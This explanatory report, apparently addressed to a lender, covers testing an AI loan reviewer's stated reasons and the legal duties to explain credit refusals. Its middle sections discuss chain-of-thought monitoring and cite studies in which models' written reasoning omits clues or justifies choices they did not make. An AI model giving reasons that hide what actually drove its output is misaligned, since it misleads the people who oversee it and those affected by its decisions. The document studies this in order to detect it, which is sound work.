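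*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's explanation can vary between runs on the same input, just as its answer can, so the logged explanation is one of many the model could have produced. It also cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate. The instruction "explain your recommendation" is therefore part of the policy, and adding it should create a new version.

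### When written reasoning is informative

METR argues that critics judge chains of thought by the wrong standard. It compares a chain of thought to a scratchpad, which a model uses when a task is too hard to do in one step. A model can take in a hint such as "a professor says A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the text to mention it. If a hint is too hard to use in one step, some of the reasoning should appear in the text.

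To test this, METR chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts, and supplied clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others required calculation, such as a note in a program's history giving the expected answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. If the model got the answer right, it must have used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without writing out the steps, only three chains of thought plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue.

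Even incomplete reasoning usually showed that there had been a clue. Another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether there had been one. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. An auditor who applied a similar detector to 1,000 decisions made without a clue would wrongly flag about 38 of them.

The result depends on counting reasoning as faithful if it shows the main steps, even if it never acknowledges the clue. By the stricter standard, which requires acknowledging the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues consistently.

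The musician's case illustrates both sides of METR's distinction. Working out his average income from 12 payslips takes several steps, so the log will probably show how the reviewer did it, including any mistake. Declining him because the file contains the number 0.33 takes no step-by-step work, so that influence could easily be missing from the log.

The lender can check how much the reasoning matters by having the reviewer answer without writing any. If the recommendations hardly change, the reasoning probably wasn't needed to reach them. Lanham and colleagues tried something similar in 2023, cutting chains of thought short and inserting errors. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer.

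Reasoning that is readable today may not stay readable. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring a model's reasoning was valuable but "fragile". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI found in its own tests in September 2026 a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, compared with earlier models.

### Reading the model's internals

Besides reading a model's text, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to some concept, and an attribution graph is a diagram of which features contributed to a particular output. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used such a graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another computed its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When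 asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which didn't match the computation in the graph.

These graphs show only part of what a model does. The Anthropic researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were much shorter than a loan file.

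Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a cheaper method called the Jacobian lens. It translates the model's internal state at any point into a ranked list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the internal state at one layer of the model. J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, measured over 1,000 prompts. W converts the final layer into a score for every word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, and "norm" and "softmax" rescale the numbers.

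In one of their experiments, the researchers first found out which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then wrote the opening of its answer so that it committed to the other one. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen. As it did so, the word "BUT" ranked high in its internal state, although no objection appeared in the text. So a logged reason can be a coherent justification for a choice the model didn't make.

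Gurnee and colleagues found that the part of the model's internal state that the lens can put into words accounts for at most 10 per cent of the state's variation, which isn't the same as 10 per cent of the reasons for a decision. That part has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one test, the researchers replaced the concept the model was about to name with another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59 per cent of the time when they changed only the part the lens reads, and 5 per cent of the time when they changed only the rest.

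But routine processing can influence the output without showing up in the lens. When the model had to continue a story in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" appeared in the readout only when the researchers asked about the tense. Clumsy spelling in the musician's form might likewise influence the reviewer without appearing in the readout. The researchers don't claim that monitoring with the lens is sufficient.

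All these methods require access to the activations, which the provider of a closed model has but its customers normally don't. A lender that runs an open model can try the methods itself, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on such a model.

Access may help less than one would hope. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the factor and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output included such a link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The study didn't test attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. For now, the lender should use internal methods to identify factors worth testing, then test them by rerunning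 the reviewer.

### Testing a stated reason

The lender can re-run the reviewer but not a loan officer, so it can test the reviewer's stated reasons more thoroughly:

1. Log the text word for word as a stated reason, with its label.
2. List the factors that the text names, and others in the file that it omits but that could matter.
3. Run the original file many times to see how often the recommendation recurs.
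4. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and run the new version equally often.
5. Record how often the reviewer makes each recommendation for each version.

The changes must be realistic, as in tests of the scoring model. Mayne and colleagues ensured this by using real people's profiles that differed in one or two details. Under version 15 the reviewer receives only scores from 0.24 to 0.35, so the lender changes the musician's score to 0.25 rather than 0.05.

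| Version of the musician's file | Declines in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 88 |
| Same facts in a different order | 86 |
| Same yearly income, paid in equal monthly amounts (named in the reasoning) | 79 |
| Score of 0.25 instead of 0.33 (not named) | 21 |
| Address in another district (not named) | 87 |
| Equal monthly income and a score of 0.25 | 12 |

Making his income regular lowered the number of declines by 9, but the margin of error is about 10, so the drop could be chance. Changing the score lowered it by 67. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moves by 15 or less. By those limits, the recommendation depended on the score and not on the irregular income.

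This is a serious fault in the review as well as in the logged reason. The lender refers people with middling scores so that something other than the score can decide their cases, but the reviewer has mostly been applying the score a second time. The lender could remove the score from the reviewer's prompt and repeat the test to see whether income then matters.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead when two factors are each enough to cause a decline. Suppose the reviewer had still declined him 85 times with regular income and 85 times with the lower score, but only 10 times with both changes. His irregular income would then have been a real but incomplete reason. The last row of the table changes both factors to check for this.

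The test also covers only the factors that someone thinks of, and some influences are hard to guess. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 runs because two of the program's inputs were named "max" and "min". When they were named "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once. Their system has an AI agent propose and test 5 to 15 edits for about $1 to $2 per case. The lender could use a similar agent, along with suggestions from its loan officers.

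The result belongs beside the stated reason in the decision record. For the musician it might read: "Stated reason: income too irregular. Declines fell from 88 in 100 to 79 when income was made regular, and to 21 when the score was changed. Stated reason not supported." As with an attribution, the entry should link to every test file and output, including the new reasoning from each run.

The lender can't test every case this way, but it can sample. Suppose it tests 50 declines a month, chosen at random:

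| Effect of changing the factor named in the reasoning | Cases |
|---|---|
| Declines fell by at least 50 percentage points | 29 |
| Declines fell by more than 15 but less than 50 points | 9 |
| Declines fell by 15 points or less, or rose | 12 |

The recommendation clearly followed the stated reason in 29 of 50 cases, or 58 per cent. With a sample this small, the true figure for that month's declines could be anywhere from about 44 to 71 per cent. The lender should log the sample result with the model and prompt versions tested, and repeat the measurement whenever either changes.

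## What to tell the person affected, and what to do when no faithful explanation exists

The man who scored 0.37 wants to know why the lender declined him, and the lender can give him a tested explanation that cites his missed payment and short address history. The woman who scored 0.22 has asked the same question, but the only reason in her record is an officer's remark that nobody can test. European and US law both require lenders to explain refusals, but they differ on how much a lender must say.

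### Explanations under European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

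The man's case clearly falls under these articles, because the system declined him and no officer saw his file. The woman's case is less clear, since an officer decided it. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). So a case can fall under Article 22 even if an officer makes the final decision. In 2024, officers approved more than a third of the applicants with scores like hers, so the score doesn't seem to have settled those cases, but that doesn't show how much weight her officer gave it.

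The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what an explanation must contain. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated the same way.

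The Court instead gave her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not remove the duty to explain it. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be enough. The lender already has two such explanations for the man.

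The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation, so a plausible story about the man's debts would not be enough. However, the judgment doesn't set out a test for faithfulness.

A company can't refuse to answer just because the information is a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

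Two newer laws cover cases in which a person makes the final decision. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing. SmarterArticles reports that applicants in these cases can request human intervention, a clear explanation and a review of the decision. The directive comes too late for the woman who was refused in May, but it would cover someone refused in the same way in December.

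The other is Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems such as credit scoring. An affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. It is less clear when this right starts. The July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for systems like the lender's to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The lender would be safer acting as if the right already applies, although one could argue that it has no effect until the high-risk rules apply.

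### Specific reasons in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to notify applicants within 30 days of receiving a completed application. According to Cohen's *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, a refusal letter must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them within 60 days. A lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

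*Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it odd. If its model penalised Sunday applications, the lender would have to mention Sunday. But the lender needn't say how or why a factor counted. It could give the man "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether his was too short.

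The commentary accepts two methods of choosing reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's result on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or for all applicants. The two baselines may produce different reasons. Both methods assume that every factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard, but the supplier's model returns only a total. The commentary allows other methods that give "substantially similar" results, but doesn't explain what that means for such a model.

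It also covers cases like the woman's. If a score falls into a "gray band" and a human reviewer then declines the application, the reasons given must come from both stages. A US lender would have to tell her the main factors behind her score of 0.22 and the officer's reasons for declining her.

The CFPB also used to have guidance on AI. Venable (2023) describes a 2022 circular that required lenders to give reasons even when they used "black-box" models that they might not understand. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders couldn't pick reasons from a sample checklist if those reasons weren't accurate. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). They were among 67 documents that it withdrew in a single notice, without disputing their content (CFPB, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*,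 2025).

Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 deal instead with disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). But lenders no longer have the bureau's clearest statement that the duty to give reasons covers opaque models.

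Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI law, which never took effect, with a narrower one covering decisions from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the new law drops annual impact assessments and the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company whose system materially influenced a refusal has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the system's role. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used.

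Applicants can have wrong data corrected, but not a score or prediction, and can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the statute doesn't require the company to tell the applicant about them. A company can also decide for itself to withhold trade secrets, as long as it tells the applicant that it has done so, whereas in the EU an authority or a court makes that decision.

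Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. They require a company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable to support that claim with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). It isn't clear when enforcement will begin, because the AI company xAI has challenged the law. A court order bars the state's attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

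### Secret scores in Houston

Teachers in Houston, Texas, went to court over scores that nobody would explain. Their school district used EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS, to rate them partly on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. SAS kept its method and code secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score. The district also said it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because this would mean redoing the analysis for everyone.

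In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. It rejected some of their other claims. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while nobody could verify them.

The court reasoned that if a public body bases important decisions on secret scores that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to overturn the policy, without making SAS publish trade secrets such as its code. The ruling relied on constitutional duties that don't bind a private lender. But the lender is in much the same position as the district, because it owes people an answer and another company holds the evidence.

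### What the supplier contract must secure

Colorado's law partly allows for this problem. A company only has to pass on the details of a system that it has received from the developer. The developer must supply what the company reasonably needs for its notices and report anything it withholds. The Court of Justice did not have to consider the problem in CK's case, because the firm that owed her an explanation had calculated the score itself.

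A lender can avoid most of the difficulty by negotiating the right terms before it makes its first decision.

| What the lender must be able to do | What the contract should secure |
|---|---|
| Identify the model behind a score | The exact release in every response, and notice before any change |
| Test an explanation | Permission to submit altered applications to the same release |
| Name the main factors | A list of every input, with its meaning and source |
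| Correct an error | A new score within a fixed number of days |
| Answer a regulator or court | Confidential disclosure of the model and its documentation |
| Answer a late complaint | The supplier keeps each release and its records as long as the lender keeps its decision records |
| Defend its use of the model | Error rates for each range of scores and each social group, open to an outside auditor |

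The permission to submit altered applications matters most, because every tested explanation the lender has depends on it. A general ban on "reverse engineering" could make those tests a breach of contract.

Some suppliers may offer ready-made reasons with each score. These can be useful, but the lender should test them like any other explanation. Under the CFPB's commentary, disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy the separate duty to give specific reasons for a refusal.

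A lender also cannot always rely on the supplier to cover its liability. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that Colorado's law voids any clause that indemnifies a party for its own discriminatory acts involving these systems.

### Two notices to the man who scored 0.37

The lender might be tempted to send him this letter:

| Sentence in the inadequate notice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "Our advanced system assesses every applicant fairly." | Neither |
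| "Unfortunately, you did not achieve a qualifying score." | The log |
| "This was mainly because your debts are high for your income." | Neither |
| "If you pay off some of your debts, you will have a good chance next time." | Neither |
| "We cannot tell you more because the system is confidential." | Neither |

The only sentence supported by any evidence is insufficient under Regulation B. The sentence about his debts is false, because his debts and income match the typical applicant's.

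The lender can write a much better letter from the records it already has:

| Sentence in the adequate notice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| "On 8 September 2026, our computer system declined your application. No loan officer reviewed it." | The log |
| "Our supplier's model, release 6.3, estimated your risk of not repaying at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. We decline every application above 0.35." | The log |
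| "Two facts raised your score above a typical applicant's: a missed payment in the past year, and only one year at your present address." | A tested explanation |
| "If you had been at that address for eight years and nothing else had differed, you would have scored 0.25, and a loan officer would have considered your application." | A tested explanation |
| "Without the missed payment, you would have scored 0.12, and we would have approved you." | A tested explanation |
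| "We do not know why the model gives these facts so much weight, and we cannot promise that it will score you the same way in future." | Neither |
| "We enclose the data we used. If anything is wrong, tell us, and we will correct it and request a new score." | The log for the data; neither for the promise |
| "You can ask a loan officer to decide your application afresh, and you can send us anything you want the officer to consider." | Neither |

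Some sentences in the second letter also rest on neither, but they state a limit or an offer and aren't presented as explanations of the decision. The lender should make these offers only if it has staff and a procedure to carry them out. The letter leaves out his Shapley values, which he could easily misread.

The woman's letter needs particularly careful wording. The log supports writing "The officer who declined your application recorded the reason 'income too irregular'", but neither the log nor a test supports writing "We declined you because your income is too irregular". If the lender can't honestly write the second sentence, it has to decide what else to offer her.

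### When the lender has no faithful explanation

The lender may lack a faithful explanation because a person made the decision, because the supplier retired the model before anyone tested it, or because a test contradicted the stated reason, as happened with the musician.

**The lender can admit that it has no faithful explanation and describe the procedure**, including which rule applied, which data it used and what it can't establish. This is honest, takes little work and lets people spot wrong data, but it gives them nothing to dispute if the data are right. Giving only this account may also be unlawful, since the Court of Justice does not accept complexity as an excuse and Regulation B requires the actual reasons. The lender should therefore always give this account, but rarely rely on it alone.

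**A person can decide afresh from the file.** This gives the applicant a new decision, so the lender doesn't have to reconstruct the old one. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is a good starting point. It requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. In the woman's case, a different officer would read her payslips without seeing the score or the first officer's remark. If that officer also refuses her, they should cite facts she can check, such as the months when her income fell below her repayments.

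The new officer's reason would still be only a stated reason, and reviewers may just confirm what the system decided. The lender can test for this by showing officers the score in a randomly chosen half of appeals. If, in 200 appeals, officers reverse 3 of the 100 decisions where they can see the score and 19 of the 100 where they can't, the score is probably influencing them, and the lender should hide it.

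The woman may have a quicker remedy, which is to apply again. Since 3 June, version 15 has automatically approved applications scoring below 0.24, so she would probably be approved if her circumstances hadn't changed. The lender should tell her this, and that version 15 expires on 3 December unless renewed.

**The lender could limit the model to a minor role** by using the score only to approve people quickly and having officers decide every other case. Nobody would be refused solely because of an unexplained score, and most good applicants would still get a fast answer. But officers would have more work. At 2024 volumes, version 15 would leave them 15,400 applications a year, including those they already see. At half an hour each, these would take 7,700 hours, or the time of four to five full-time officers. The lender would also have to check that the score's role was minor in practice,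 which it wasn't in the musician's case.

**The lender can replace the model with a readable one.** The formula then explains the score, and the lender no longer needs the supplier's cooperation for each test. The lender has to change its systems and may lose some accuracy. If that loss is small, this is the best permanent solution.

An organisation can **stop using the model**, as Houston's district agreed to do in dismissals for as long as the scores remained unverifiable. This is the right choice when a wrong decision would do serious harm and the organisation can neither test the model nor offer a proper fresh decision. For the lender, it would mean longer waits for everyone and more decisions by officers, whose reasons are also hard to verify. A lender that could not get permission to test the supplier's model should still consider stopping.

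### Accuracy and appeal instead of explanation

Some people think the effort to explain decisions is misplaced. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often relies on treatments nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, an applicant is better off with an accurate model and an appeal that can reverse mistakes than with an account of how the model reached its score. According to SmarterArticles, three researchers in Germany found that the most popular explanation methods cannot show people whether the decision about them was wrong.

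The comparison with medicine is weaker for lending because a trial follows both the patients who received a drug and those who didn't, while the lender has no outcomes for the people it declined. It therefore can't use its default figures to find the kind of error the man is complaining about. Even if it lent to some declined applicants at random, the results would describe them as a group and not him in particular.

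An appeal also works badly if the person doesn't know what to appeal against. The Court of Justice said in CK's case that people who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of their right to contest it. The man, for example, has no reason to dispute the missed payment unless he knows it counted.

Still, the critics are right that when the lender has no tested explanation, someone should read the documents and make a fresh decision. That can correct a mistake even if nobody has been able to explain it, and an applicant given an invented reason may decide not to appeal.
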